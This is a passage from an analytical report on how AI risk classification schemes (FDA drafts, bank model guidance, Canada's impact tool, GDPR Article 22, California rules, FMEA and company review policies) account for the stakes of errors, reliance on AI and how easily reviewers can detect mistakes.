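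The FDA illustrates the ratings with two invented drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home. The model risk is high because influence and consequence are both high. The model's output alone would determine who stays, and a participant wrongly classed as low-risk could have the reaction where proper treatment is not available.

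Drug B is an injectable drug in multidose vials. An AI system examines images of every vial to check that it contains the right volume, and the manufacturer separately measures a representative sample from each batch before release. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the FDA rates the AI system's influence as low because of the sampled measurements, so the model risk is medium.

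The vial example shows the appeal of rating influence and its main weakness. Suppose a manufacturer measures 50 vials from a batch of 10,000. If a badly adjusted camera leads the AI to pass 1,000 underfilled vials, the sample has about a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them. If the AI passes only ten, scattered through the batch, the chance is about 5%. The sample is therefore very likely to catch a fault that affects the whole line but unlikely to catch isolated mistakes. Only the AI checks each of the other 9,950 vials individually.

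The low influence rating applies to both kinds of fault. It is based on whether other evidence exists, not on which errors that evidence could reveal. To catch isolated errors, a manufacturer would need a different check, such as weighing every vial.

The draft mentions detectability only in footnote 22, which explains decision consequence. There the FDA recommends considering both the severity of an adverse outcome and the probability that it would occur. It adds that some risk management tools also take into account "the ability to detect the harm (detectability)", and refers readers to its 2023 guidance on computational models of medical devices. But the FDA does not ask drug companies to rate detectability, and its definition concerns detecting the harm, which may come well after the last chance to notice the error.

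The two kinds of vial fault have the same influence rating but very different chances of discovery, so the influence rating doesn't fully account for detectability. The FDA could still defend omitting detectability by saying that influence already accounts for checks, and it is fair to worry that rating both would credit the manufacturer's sample twice.

In the Drug A example, suppose the company telephoned each participant at home every two hours. The AI alone would still decide who went home, so its influence would stay high. The company could ask for a lower consequence rating because the calls would make an untreated reaction less likely. But the reaction would be just as dangerous as before, and a single consequence rating would not show that, as in Kandikatla and Radeljić's matrix.

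In June 2026 the FDA still listed the document as a draft that was not for implementation. The following month, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain.

### Bank models after SR 11-7

For fifteen years, US banks managed the risks of their models under guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable in itself, but supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

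Under this guidance, the rigour of oversight increases with a model's "materiality", which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how significant the model's output is to the bank's business decisions, and a bank can measure it by, for instance, the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Purpose is the nature and importance of the model's job, and a model that helps the bank meet regulatory requirements generally ranks above one that does not. Materiality is thus mostly about stakes, although exposure also partly reflects how much the bank relies on the model. Banks also consider a model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions it makes.

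The agencies accept that similar models may present different risks at two banks. The European Commission wants an AI system to have the same class in every member state, but a bank rates its own use of a model and can consider its own portfolio and procedures. Differences in ratings are easier to allow when the organisation that assigns the rating also uses the model and answers to a supervisor who can return to check it.

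Once a model has been rated, the depth of its review matters. The agencies describe "effective challenge", in which experts with enough independence and standing to force changes criticise the model throughout its life. These experts examine the model's design and performance but need not look at individual loan decisions. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

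Banks are meant to notice errors through "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. This can reveal a credit model's wrong approvals, because the bank sees those borrowers stop paying, but not its wrong refusals, because the bank never learns that those applicants would have repaid. Both errors come from the same model, with the same materiality. The agencies acknowledge that outcomes analysis depends on the data available, but they do not treat missing outcomes as a reason to rate a model higher.

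SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies consider both too new and fast-changing to include, and leave the controls to each bank's own risk management. The guidance therefore covers a traditional model that estimates default risk but not a chatbot that drafts the credit memo, even though a plausible but wrong sentence in the memo may be harder to notice than a default rate that drifts away from the forecast. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

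The United Kingdom's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, set out its principles in 2023 in supervisory statement SS1/23. It expects banks to sort models into tiers by materiality and complexity. In judging complexity, banks can consider how difficult an AI model is to interpret or explain. This criterion is closer to detectability than the American materiality rating is, but like the Brazilian bill's auditability criterion, it doesn't quite measure detectability.

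### Canada's scored questionnaire

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to systems that make or support an administrative decision at any point in the process, even if an officer makes the final decision. It covers, for example, a system that summarises a client's information for an officer deciding on eligibility.

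The directive would probably also cover the tool that misfiled the disability claimant's letter. It applies to systems that replace or assist human judgement, and it takes some judgement to recognise that a letter about an appointment is medical evidence. A department might argue that filing is one of the repetitive clerical tasks the guide excludes, such as checking that a client has filled in every mandatory field. If the directive does cover the tool, Canada's rules apply to an error that falls under the EU AI Act's exemptions.

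Covered systems receive one of four impact levels, from Level I, with little or no impact, to Level IV, with very high impact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* calculates the level from 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Questions about data carry the most points, 55, followed by 52 for the impact on people, which includes how long the effects last and how reversible they are. The other questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the decision. A score of up to 25% gives Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

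Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation, data quality, audit trails and ways to challenge a decision. If a department scores at least 80% on these, the tool deducts 15% from the project's risk score. A project with 90 risk points has 53% of the maximum and belongs in Level III. If it earns at least 62 of the 77 points for safeguards, its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it moves to Level II.

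That one-level drop can remove a human from the decision. In its 2023 wording, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but allows decisions at Levels I and II without direct human involvement. The government has since amended the directive, though its page on the assessment tool still describes human involvement as increasing with the level. Good audit trails might therefore let a department stop checking each case. The damage is limited, since a 15% deduction can never lower a project by more than one level. The trails may also help people find errors later, but only if someone reads them.

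The tool has no separate score for detectability, and one of its instructions could make hard-to-notice errors look safe. Under that instruction, a department that does not know the answer to a question selects the option with the lowest score. A department that has never measured how its system fails will know fewer answers than one that has, so it may receive a lower level. Giving unknown answers the maximum score instead would give departments a reason to find out.

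From Level II upwards, the directive also requires a peer review. According to a Government of Canada guide, experts examine the impact assessment and its supporting documents before the system goes into use. They can point out that officers will have no way to notice a certain error, but they do not review the decisions themselves.

### Human involvement as a threshold in Europe and California

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only on limited grounds, and the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 22 does not apply if a human is sufficiently involved in the decision. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, human involvement does not change a system's class.

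The threshold would be useless if any signature were enough. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), says human participation has to be active and more than a symbolic gesture. In one of its examples, a decision is not solely automated because a person reviews an automated recommendation and takes other factors into account before deciding. In another, a decision about pay is solely automated because a factory calculates each worker's pay from automatically monitored productivity and nobody considers the amount. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes European guidelines that also bar organisations from avoiding Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement".

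The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. Schufa, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay, and banks used this score when deciding on loans. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender has the final say. In this case, the bank almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

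How often decision-makers depart from an AI's output can be a misleading measure of their involvement. If a tool is wrong in 1% of cases, a perfect reviewer will agree with it in 99% of cases, and a reviewer who never reads anything will agree in 100%. These rates are almost the same, although only the first reviewer catches the errors. To tell the two reviewers apart, an organisation needs to know which outputs were wrong.

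The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has suggested ways to measure how well people review automated decisions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes tracking the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides. It also recommends regularly injecting anomalies, where this is safe, and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. Other items are a maximum workload per shift and audits of a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%. Together, these would give a fairly full picture of how thoroughly operators review decisions and an estimate of the share of errors they catch.

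But the checklist is for self-assessment, and the EDPS does not use it to determine when the law requires human oversight or whether a reviewer's involvement is enough to escape Article 22. Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight. The EDPS also warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly has a design problem and should not go into production until someone fixes it. That warning applies to every scheme that gives credit for review.

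A threshold can also leave people worse off with a reviewer than without one. Suppose a lender's AI wrongly refuses 50 applicants. A conscientious but hurried reviewer catches 30% of these errors, so 35 people are still refused loans, and Article 22 no longer protects them. Without the reviewer, all 50 would be wrongly refused, but they could demand human intervention. If 20 did so and won, 30 would be left without a loan. The figures are invented, and people may have other ways to complain in both cases. The example shows only that a mediocre check before the decision can protect people less than the rights it displaces.

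California's privacy regulator adopted a similar threshold in 2025. Its rules on automated decision-making cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

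The Californian test is unusually specific about what reviewers must compare the output with, because it requires them to analyse other information. But it sets no minimum review time and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A recruiter who spends 40 seconds reading an AI score beside a CV might satisfy it, even if the AI had wrongly left out a page of that CV before the recruiter saw it.

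### The schemes compared

The table shows what each scheme considers when it decides which rules apply or how strict they should be.

| Scheme | Stakes | Reliance | Review depth | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support | Mainly as a backstop for the gravest risks | Yes: clinicians must not rely primarily on the advice | Presumed, with usability testing only in some cases | Partly: clinicians must be able to see the basis of the advice, and urgent uses fail |
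| FDA draft on AI in drug submissions | Yes: decision consequence | Yes: model influence | Indirectly: sampled checks can lower influence | Mentioned in a footnote but not rated |
| Federal Reserve guidance, SR 26-2 | Yes: exposure and purpose | Partly, through exposure | Follows from the rating | Not rated; outcomes analysis may reveal errors later |
| UK bank principles, SS1/23 | Yes: materiality | Partly, through materiality | Follows from the tier | Partly: complexity can include difficulty of interpretation |
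| Canada's directive and Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tool | Yes, including duration and reversibility | Little: assisting an officer is enough for the rules to apply | Mostly follows from the level | No separate score; unknown answers get the lowest score |
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes: legal or similarly significant effects | Yes: "solely" automated, or a score that the decision-maker draws on strongly | Yes: involvement must be meaningful, but nobody has to measure it | No |
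| California's rules | Yes: significant decisions | Yes: technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions | Yes: reviewers must analyse the output and other information | No |

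## Scoring detection as a separate factor: from engineering to AI

Engineers often rate detection separately. MD+DI's *Risk Analysis*, a trade article for medical device makers, uses the example of a catheter with a connector that a worker glues or welds to a tube. A bad joint can leak. The manufacturer can make bad joints rarer, or it can add a leak test that finds them before the catheter reaches a patient. Either step lowers the probability of harm, but a single rating for that probability would not show whether the joints had improved or the manufacturer was relying on the test.

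### Failure mode and effects analysis

The best-known method that rates detection is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). It began in military and industrial work and is now common in health care (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026, *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*). A team maps a process and lists the ways each step could fail (failure modes). It then rates each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection. A detection rating of 10 means the failure is hardest to detect. Multiplying the three ratings gives the risk priority number (RPN), which runs from 1 to 1,000, and the team usually deals with the highest numbers first.

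In the formula for expected harm, occurrence corresponds to the number of errors, severity to the harm per error, and detection to the share of errors that the checks miss.

The ratings are meaningful only on a stated scale. Kornek and Bert (2024), in *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy*, give the scale their hospital department in Erlangen, Germany, uses. A severity rating of 10 means premature death, and 4 means mild side effects. An occurrence rating of 4 means once a month, 3 means several times a year, and 2 means once a year. A detection rating of 9 means half of the failures go undetected, 4 means 1% do, and 2 means 0.2% do.

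Suppose a team rates two failures 10 for severity and 3 for occurrence, but rates one 9 for detection and the other 2. Their RPNs are 270 and 60. Either failure could kill a patient, and each happens, say, four times a year. On the Erlangen scale, the failure rated 9 for detection gets past the checks twice a year, and the one rated 2 does so about once in 125 years. A team that rated only severity and occurrence would give both the same score.

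RPNs also distort the size of such differences, because the ratings are ranks, not quantities. The hard-to-detect failure escapes 250 times as often as the other, but its RPN is only 4.5 times as high.

Multiplying the ratings can also rank a grave failure below a moderate one. Ratings of 10, 2 and 2 give an RPN of 40, while 4, 4 and 4 give 64. In Erlangen, the potentially fatal failure would happen once a year and escape the checks about once in 500 years. The moderate one would happen every month and escape about once in eight years. Over 500 years, about 60 patients would suffer mild side effects and one might die. Some people would accept that ranking, but a team that only multiplies its ratings may not realise it has made that choice.

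Different ratings can also produce the same score, which is another problem. MD+DI points out that three five-point scales allow 125 combinations of ratings but only 30 different products. Quality Digest (2020) describes two failures, rated 10, 8, 3 and 3, 8, 10, that both have an RPN of 240, although one can kill the few customers it reaches and the other mildly annoys many.

Careful teams did not rely on the RPN alone. Quality Digest notes that the older car-industry method already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a trade body whose manuals many car suppliers follow, also advised against RPN thresholds in its machinery manual, *MFMEA-2:2012*.

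### Giving severity precedence

In 2019, AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook. Suppliers to both American and German carmakers had been using two different sets of rating tables, which VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) says caused confusion. The new handbook also replaced the RPN with a look-up table for "action priority" (AIAG, 2019).

The team still rates severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but it no longer multiplies them. The table assigns each combination a high, medium or low priority, giving the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. For a high priority, the team must improve its controls or document why the existing ones are good enough. For a medium priority it should act, and for a low one it could. The software vendor Relyence prints the full table in its help page *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*,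 and these are the results for six failures:

| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 9 | 270 | High |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 60 | Low |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 | Low |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 | Low |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 120 | High |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 125 | Low |

The last two rows show the change most clearly. Their RPNs are almost equal, with the moderate failure slightly ahead, but the new method gives the potentially fatal failure a high priority and the moderate one a low priority. The method only partly solves the problem with 10, 2, 2 and 4, 4, 4, because the grave failure now ties with the moderate one instead of ranking below it.

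Detection carries the least weight, but it can still decide the result. The first two rows differ only in detection, yet they are at opposite ends of the scale. Across the whole table, the detection rating can change the priority in 47 of the 100 combinations of severity and occurrence.

When severity is 9 or 10 and occurrence is at least 6, the priority is high no matter how easy the failure is to detect. A manufacturer therefore can't use inspections to lower the priority of a severe and frequent failure. A regulator worried about vendors who promise human review might want a similar rule.

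The treatment of rare failures would be riskier to copy. If occurrence is 1, the priority is low even when severity and detection are both 10. This makes sense for a part whose design rules out the failure. But a company that estimates its AI's error rate from the errors people have noticed may miss almost all of the hard-to-notice ones. It could then rate occurrence 1 and never have to consider detection.

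Rangel and colleagues argue that detection should get the least weight because preventing an error works better than catching it later. That is persuasive for a hospital that can redesign its own process. But a company that buys an AI model often can't change the model's error rate, so better checks may be the main improvement it can make.

Kornek and Bert compared the workload of the two methods in a simulation. They generated 10,000 random sets of ratings, then randomly improved occurrence or detection until each failure was acceptable. Action priority required 1.7 extra measures per failure, and the RPN required 3.6. The new method therefore saves work, but a simulation of ratings cannot show whether the omitted measures would have protected real patients.

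### How far raters agree

If a detection rating is to determine a legal tier, different people need to rate the same failure similarly. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from radiotherapy, where FMEA is well established.

In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, Koh, Tan and colleagues (2025) had three medical physicists at a cancer centre in Singapore rate 96 failure modes. Three radiation therapists, who treat the patients, rated 47 of them. All six had been briefed on the same scale. Koh and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect agreement and below 0.5 is low.

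Among the physicists, agreement on severity ranged from 0.83 to 0.95 across the parts of the process, while agreement on detection ranged from 0.58 to 0.95. When Koh and colleagues added the therapists' ratings, agreement on detection fell from 0.95 to 0.39 for assessing whether a patient was suitable, and from 0.89 to 0.30 for the treatment itself. Drops this large are hard to dismiss, even though six people at one hospital are a small sample and the coefficient can also be low when different failures receive similar ratings.

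Rangel and colleagues found the same weakness within a single profession. Nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario rated 63 failure modes, discussed the ones they disagreed on most, and could then revise their ratings. They still disagreed more about detection than about severity or occurrence.

Two other studies found wide disagreement in scoring but did not isolate detection. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that individual ratings of severity, occurrence or detection at a British radiotherapy centre differed by more than five points for 17 of 34 failure modes. In *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Ashley and Armitage (2010) compared averaging a team's individual scores for chemotherapy errors with agreeing on scores through discussion. The two methods gave different results for almost three-fifths of 30 failure modes,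 and discussion put almost twice as many above the cut-off for action.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, two institutions rated the risk that a spreadsheet for calculating treatment times becomes corrupted. This risk ranked first at one institution and fifteenth at the other, where the detection rating was almost three times lower. That institution also checked its manual calculation a second time and measured the dose in every patient. The raters were supposed to ignore some of these safeguards, but may have considered them anyway.

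A detection rating can therefore combine how easy an error is to notice with how thorough the review is, so in effect it predicts the catch rate at a particular site. Rangel and colleagues dealt with this by telling their physicists exactly which checks to assume, including a thorough chart check and the therapists' checks before treatment. A regulator would have to do the same, because otherwise a provider could get a better rating by assuming a better reviewer.

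A classification of AI deployments would also have to define what each detection rating means. In *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability*, a 5 means that staff find 50–60% of failures, so 40–50% escape. In Erlangen, a 5 means that 2% escape. The templates in Elahi's *Safety Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2022) use a five-point scale on which a 2 covers any chance of detection from 10% up to 90%. If an AI system made 100 errors, a rating of 2 could mean that anywhere from about 10 to 90 of them go unnoticed.

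Assessors do not yet agree closely enough on detection scores for a legal threshold to rely on them. Even small differences can matter. In Singapore, the three physicists rated a failure in which a patient's irregular breathing may cause the treatment to miss part of the tumour. Their detection scores ranged from 5 to 8. With their average severity of 7 and an occurrence of 4 or 5, the action priority would be medium for a detection score of 5 and high for a score of 8. If that difference decided whether a company had to follow expensive rules, the company would look for an assessor who chose 5.

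Unlike the raters in these studies, an AI provider would benefit from a low score. MD+DI warns that device makers are tempted to assume clinicians will detect hazards, and then fail to remove those hazards at the source.

Expressing detection ratings as numbers makes them seem more precise than they are. Some disagreement over ratings would not make them unusable in law, since courts regularly apply disputable words such as "significant" and "proper". But the ratings are more useful within one organisation, where a gap between a physicist's 3 and a therapist's 8 may reveal that one of them knows about a check the other has never seen anyone perform. A regulator who wanted a threshold could ask for a measured catch rate on deliberately planted errors instead of an expert's guess.

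The new method, action priority, doesn't remove the problem of raters' differences either. Rangel and colleagues say that it was less sensitive to differences in scoring and took less than half the time. But it selected 8 of the 63 failures for action when they used the average ratings, and 38 when they used the worst rating that anyone gave. The older method selected 24 and 30, though part of its apparent stability is artificial, because it always selects the top quarter of RPNs.

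### Failures that nobody lists

Agreement would not prove that a team was right, or that it had considered the right failures. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* compared hospital teams' ratings for the use of two antibiotics with the hospital trust's incident reports and found no significant correlation for severity or probability. The teams had also left out missed doses, the kind of failure staff reported most often.

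Detection ratings are even harder to check this way, because incident reports leave out the errors that nobody noticed.

Missed doses are omissions, like the letter missing from the disability claimant's medical folder. Kornek and Bert kept their template of radiotherapy failures manageable by deliberately excluding omissions, on the assumption that staff carry out every step. An AI deployer who made the same assumption would overlook some of the errors that are hardest to notice.

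FMEA also doesn't rate how long a failure takes to notice. Rangel and colleagues point out that some failures affect one patient, while others affect many before the next round of quality checks finds them. Of the 35 failures they list in treatment planning systems, eight could affect several patients. They suggest a fourth rating for the number of people a failure could affect. This rating would suit AI systems well, since one faulty update can affect every user of a product.

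### Why medical-device risk management has no separate score

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, does not make detection a separate factor. Like the EU AI Act, the standard defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so detection counts only as part of probability, as Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to risk management for medical devices and ISO 14971* explains.

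The standard takes this approach because it is about harm to people, whereas FMEA starts from failures. Some failures hurt no one, and a device can cause harm while working as designed, as when a patient reacts badly to a material the designer specified. In the practitioner discussion *Probability of Occurrence*, Randall (2023) says that under the standard and its companion report, FMEA is an accepted technique for analysing risk but does not count as risk management. ICON's *Managing risk for medical devices* (2025) reports that some experts on an ISO committee missed this distinction. They believed that the standard required FMEA, and concluded that it was irrelevant to biological and clinical risks.

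A separate score would also risk crediting the same check twice, as with the sampled vials in the FDA's example. According to MD+DI, adding a detection score means the probability rating has to become the probability of a hazardous condition *before* anyone detects it. Combining that probability with detection then gives the probability of harm again.

Scoring detection separately is useful because it shows what the probability of an uncaught error depends on. Suppose one AI tool makes errors in 1% of its outputs and reviewers catch 90% of them, while another makes errors in 0.1% of its outputs and nobody checks it. In both cases, one output in a thousand contains an uncaught error. If the reviewers become busy and their catch rate halves to 45%, the first tool's rate rises to 5.5 per thousand, while the second's stays the same. An assessor who records only the final probability has no reason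 to ask about the reviewers' workload.

Manufacturers can keep both kinds of record. Elahi, who has contributed to ISO 14971, includes a detection rating in his FMEA templates alongside a column for whether the failure affects safety. MD+DI describes another option, which treats detection as a correction to the probability rating. A factor of 1 would leave the rating unchanged, a lower factor would reflect good detection, and a higher one poor detection. This avoids a third separate score while keeping the adjustment visible.

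### Detection in AI risk schemes

Some AI schemes have taken up the idea, but they differ in where they account for detection. The chip maker NVIDIA includes it in a score for its own models, while the FDA's draft on drug submissions rates only influence and consequence. Three schemes for wider use show how much the method of combining detection with the other ratings matters.

The OECD's catalogue entry *AI Inherent Risk Scale (AIIRS)* describes a scale for tasks that people carry out with generative AI, for example in teaching and research. (The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.) The user rates a task on three criteria:

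- **Epistemic dependence** is how far the task needs the AI's account of the world to be correct.
- **Verifiability** is the basis on which someone can check the output. The scale distinguishes between embedded, external and unsourced ways of checking.
- **Consequences of error** covers the effect on decisions, records or outcomes, especially beyond the task itself.

A task's risk level (low, medium or high) is the worst of its three ratings. This makes the scale hard to game, because nobody can offset an uncheckable output by pointing to mild consequences, or grave consequences by promising that the output is easy to check.

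But the same rule discards much of the information in the verifiability rating. It rates two tasks with grave consequences as high risk even if a user can check one in seconds and cannot check the other at all. These tasks are like the failures with RPNs of 270 and 60, which the detection rating was supposed to separate. If an unsourced answer rates as high risk, so does a low-stakes task such as getting family quiz trivia from a chatbot that gives no sources.

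The scale identifies tasks that may need redesign, safeguards or oversight. It does not decide whether someone may use AI, so a high rating for the quiz would be an inconvenience but would not prohibit it. The scale excludes AI agents that act on their own, whose outputs people may not check individually. The catalogue lists no use cases, and the OECD states that it has neither vetted nor endorsed the tools there. Until someone tests whether different users give the same task the same rating, the scale is best treated as a checklist.

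*AI Mismatches*, the 2025 study with the fitness tracker example, has a stronger empirical basis. Saxena and colleagues started with 261 cases of harm from incident databases and research, and added 64 widely used applications and 449 industry case studies. Five researchers labelled the factors that seemed to explain each outcome and spent a year sorting them in weekly discussions. They also consulted about 20 academics, five data scientists and three designers.

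The result is seven grids, each with three levels on both axes. One grid plots how easy an error is to detect against how much effort it takes to fix. A team planning an AI product discusses and decides where the idea belongs, and colours show how risky each position is. This helps the team judge how severe the consequences of errors would be, and the team then compares that severity with the model's expected performance.

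Detection counts toward severity here, whereas ISO 14971 counts it toward probability. The reasoning is that an error does more damage if nobody finds it. This is true of an error that repeats or grows, such as a faulty trading rule, but less so of a wrong injection, which is equally harmful whether the nurse notices a minute later or never. Detecting that error helps only before the injection, when it lowers the probability of harm.

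Saxena and colleagues handle detection and stakes together sensibly. They call for comprehensive risk mitigation when errors are both severe and hard to detect, but see no need to detect mild errors such as miscounted steps. A rule based only on the worst rating can't make that distinction.

The same product can defensibly be placed in different positions on the grid, because the grid does not specify what resources the checker has. Saxena and colleagues put legal motions written by ChatGPT in a high-risk position, partly because invented citations are difficult to detect. A judge who only reads the motion may find them convincing. But a clerk with a legal database can find the invented ones quickly by looking up each case, which is tedious but not difficult.

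The seven grids have had only a preliminary test, in which Saxena and colleagues applied them to six real AI systems in three pairs. One pair consists of a tool that scores reports of child maltreatment and a later one that offers help to families with newborns. The grids explain why the first system caused more trouble, but the researchers already knew how both had turned out. A fairer test would give the grids to teams that do not know the outcome and compare their predictions.

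The third scheme comes from Kandikatla and Radeljić, who in October 2025 proposed matching human oversight to risk and included detectability in a single consequence rating. Their phrase, "detectability of an error prior to adverse outcomes", is the most precise definition of the three because it specifies that detection must come before the harm, but they give no scale for rating detectability.

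They do not rate detection in any of their three worked examples. For an AI system that recommends whether a bank should grant a loan, they rate consequence as high because of financial losses, penalties, damage to reputation and breaches of fair-lending rules. They do not mention the wrong refusals that a bank never discovers. For a system that schedules patients' appointments, they rate consequence as low, since errors cause delays and inconvenience. A patient with two bookings at the same hour will complain, but one whose follow-up scan the system never books may not know that there should have been one. The examples illustrate the framework but do not test it, and they involve no independent raters.

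The framework's risk rating is also circular. It determines how closely people supervise the system, but it depends on how likely they are to detect an error, which depends partly on that supervision. A hospital might rate a system as low risk because a clerk checks every appointment. The framework would then recommend letting the system run largely by itself, with people stepping in only for anomalies. That would end the clerk's checks, which were the reason for the low rating.

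FMEA worksheets offer a simple way out of this circle, because they have a second set of columns in which the team rates the failure again after changing the controls. The hospital would have to rate the scheduling system both with and without the clerk before deciding that it no longer needed the clerk.

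## What companies and agencies ask before they deploy AI

Few organisations put each AI system through a method as detailed as FMEA. Most start with a short set of questions to decide which systems need a closer look. Many of these questions are public, but most of the answers and later reviews stay private. Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 cases in its programme for sensitive uses since 2019, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), but it publishes case studies of only a few.

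### Microsoft's sensitive uses

Microsoft requires an extra review if the foreseeable use or misuse of an AI system meets any of three criteria. The first is "a consequential impact on an individual's legal status or life opportunities", as with a system that prioritises access to health care. The other two are significant physical or psychological injury, and restrictions on human rights. All three concern what is at stake, so an employee can apply them without considering whether anyone would notice an error.

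Whether an employee flags a tool like the one that misfiled the disability claimant's letter depends heavily on how the first criterion is worded. Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes that criterion more narrowly than the 2026 wording, as AI that might "directly result in" the denial of services such as housing or health care, and a filing tool does not directly deny anyone a service. Under the 2026 wording, an employee who thinks about where the letters go should flag the tool, although a hurried one may still conclude that it only sorts post.

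Once a case reaches the reviewers, they can consider much more than the stakes. The training page describes a law enforcement agency that wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. All three uses met at least one criterion. Microsoft declined to support face recognition at traffic stops because neither the technology nor its surroundings were mature enough to limit the harm from the system's mistakes. It agreed to a trial inside the prisons, with human control, staff training and a channel for feedback.

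The difference may be partly due to how easily officers can notice errors, though Microsoft does not explain it that way. A prison officer can check a match against the file of someone who is supposed to be in the building, while a police officer at the roadside has less information to check it against and less time.

The review of Copilot Health, a chatbot for health questions, dealt with an error that is hard to notice. A user might ask about calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight. Microsoft recognised that even a correct answer might then be useless, and designed the chatbot to ask follow-up questions. A clinician who checked only the answer against a medical textbook would have found nothing wrong. The reviewers found the problem by considering what the user might leave out, but they chose to review the product because it was about health.

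### Testing the overseers

The most demanding published rule about human review is in the second version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (Microsoft, 2022). It required product teams to identify who would oversee each system and what those people would need to interpret its behaviour, override it and stay aware of automation bias. Teams then had to choose metrics, evaluate on a nearly finished version whether overseers could do their job "in realistic conditions of system use", and record the results.

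This rule applied to all of Microsoft's AI systems, whatever their stakes. It went further than the FDA's guidance on clinical software, which says developers may need usability testing in some cases. A team could have satisfied Microsoft's rule by planting errors and testing whether overseers noticed them.

But a team could have chosen an easier metric, such as whether overseers could find the "stop" button. Microsoft let each team set its own pass mark, and a team that missed it needed only an agreed plan for managing the gap. Where a customer controlled the oversight, Microsoft had to give guidance on how to evaluate it. That exception matters because the people checking the output are often the customer's staff.

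Microsoft rewrote the Standard in 2026 and added a chapter on deploying other companies' AI applications. Microsoft's summary of that chapter covers guidance and training for overseers, as well as a way to override or halt the system. It is unclear from the summary whether anyone must still test the overseers.

Two of Microsoft's own deployments show why such a test would help. In its human resources department, AI drafts answers to employees' questions, and advisers review each draft before it goes out. Microsoft reports that the department handles 20% more cases, which means about 17% less time per case if the advisers work the same hours. They may have saved all of that time on research, which is what the tool is for, or some of it on checking drafts. The published figures cover only the number of cases and how many advisers use the tool, so they don't show whether advisers spend less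 time checking.

The other deployment answers staff questions about software licences and links each answer to the exact clause it relies on. The link makes it easy to notice when the tool misquotes a clause, but not when it fails to retrieve a relevant one.

### Conditions that developers set for their customers

Companies that supply AI models restrict what their customers may do with them. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 covered customers who used its models to advise consumers or make decisions about them in fields such as law, health care, insurance, finance, employment and housing. A professional qualified in the field had to review the output before it became final, and the customer had to disclose the use of AI. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review, and providing tailored legal or medical advice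 without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

These rules sort uses by field and then specify who must do the review. Requiring a qualified reviewer is sensible, because a pharmacist will notice a dangerous dose that a layperson would miss. But a qualified reviewer may still lack the evidence needed to catch an error, such as the transcript that would show that an examination in a clinical note was invented. Neither policy set a minimum review time or required customers to show that their professionals catch errors.

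Disclosure could also help the people affected find errors. A tenant who knows that AI helped assess her application has a reason to ask which documents it used, which gives her a chance to find any error, though often only after she has been refused.

### The UK government's toolkit

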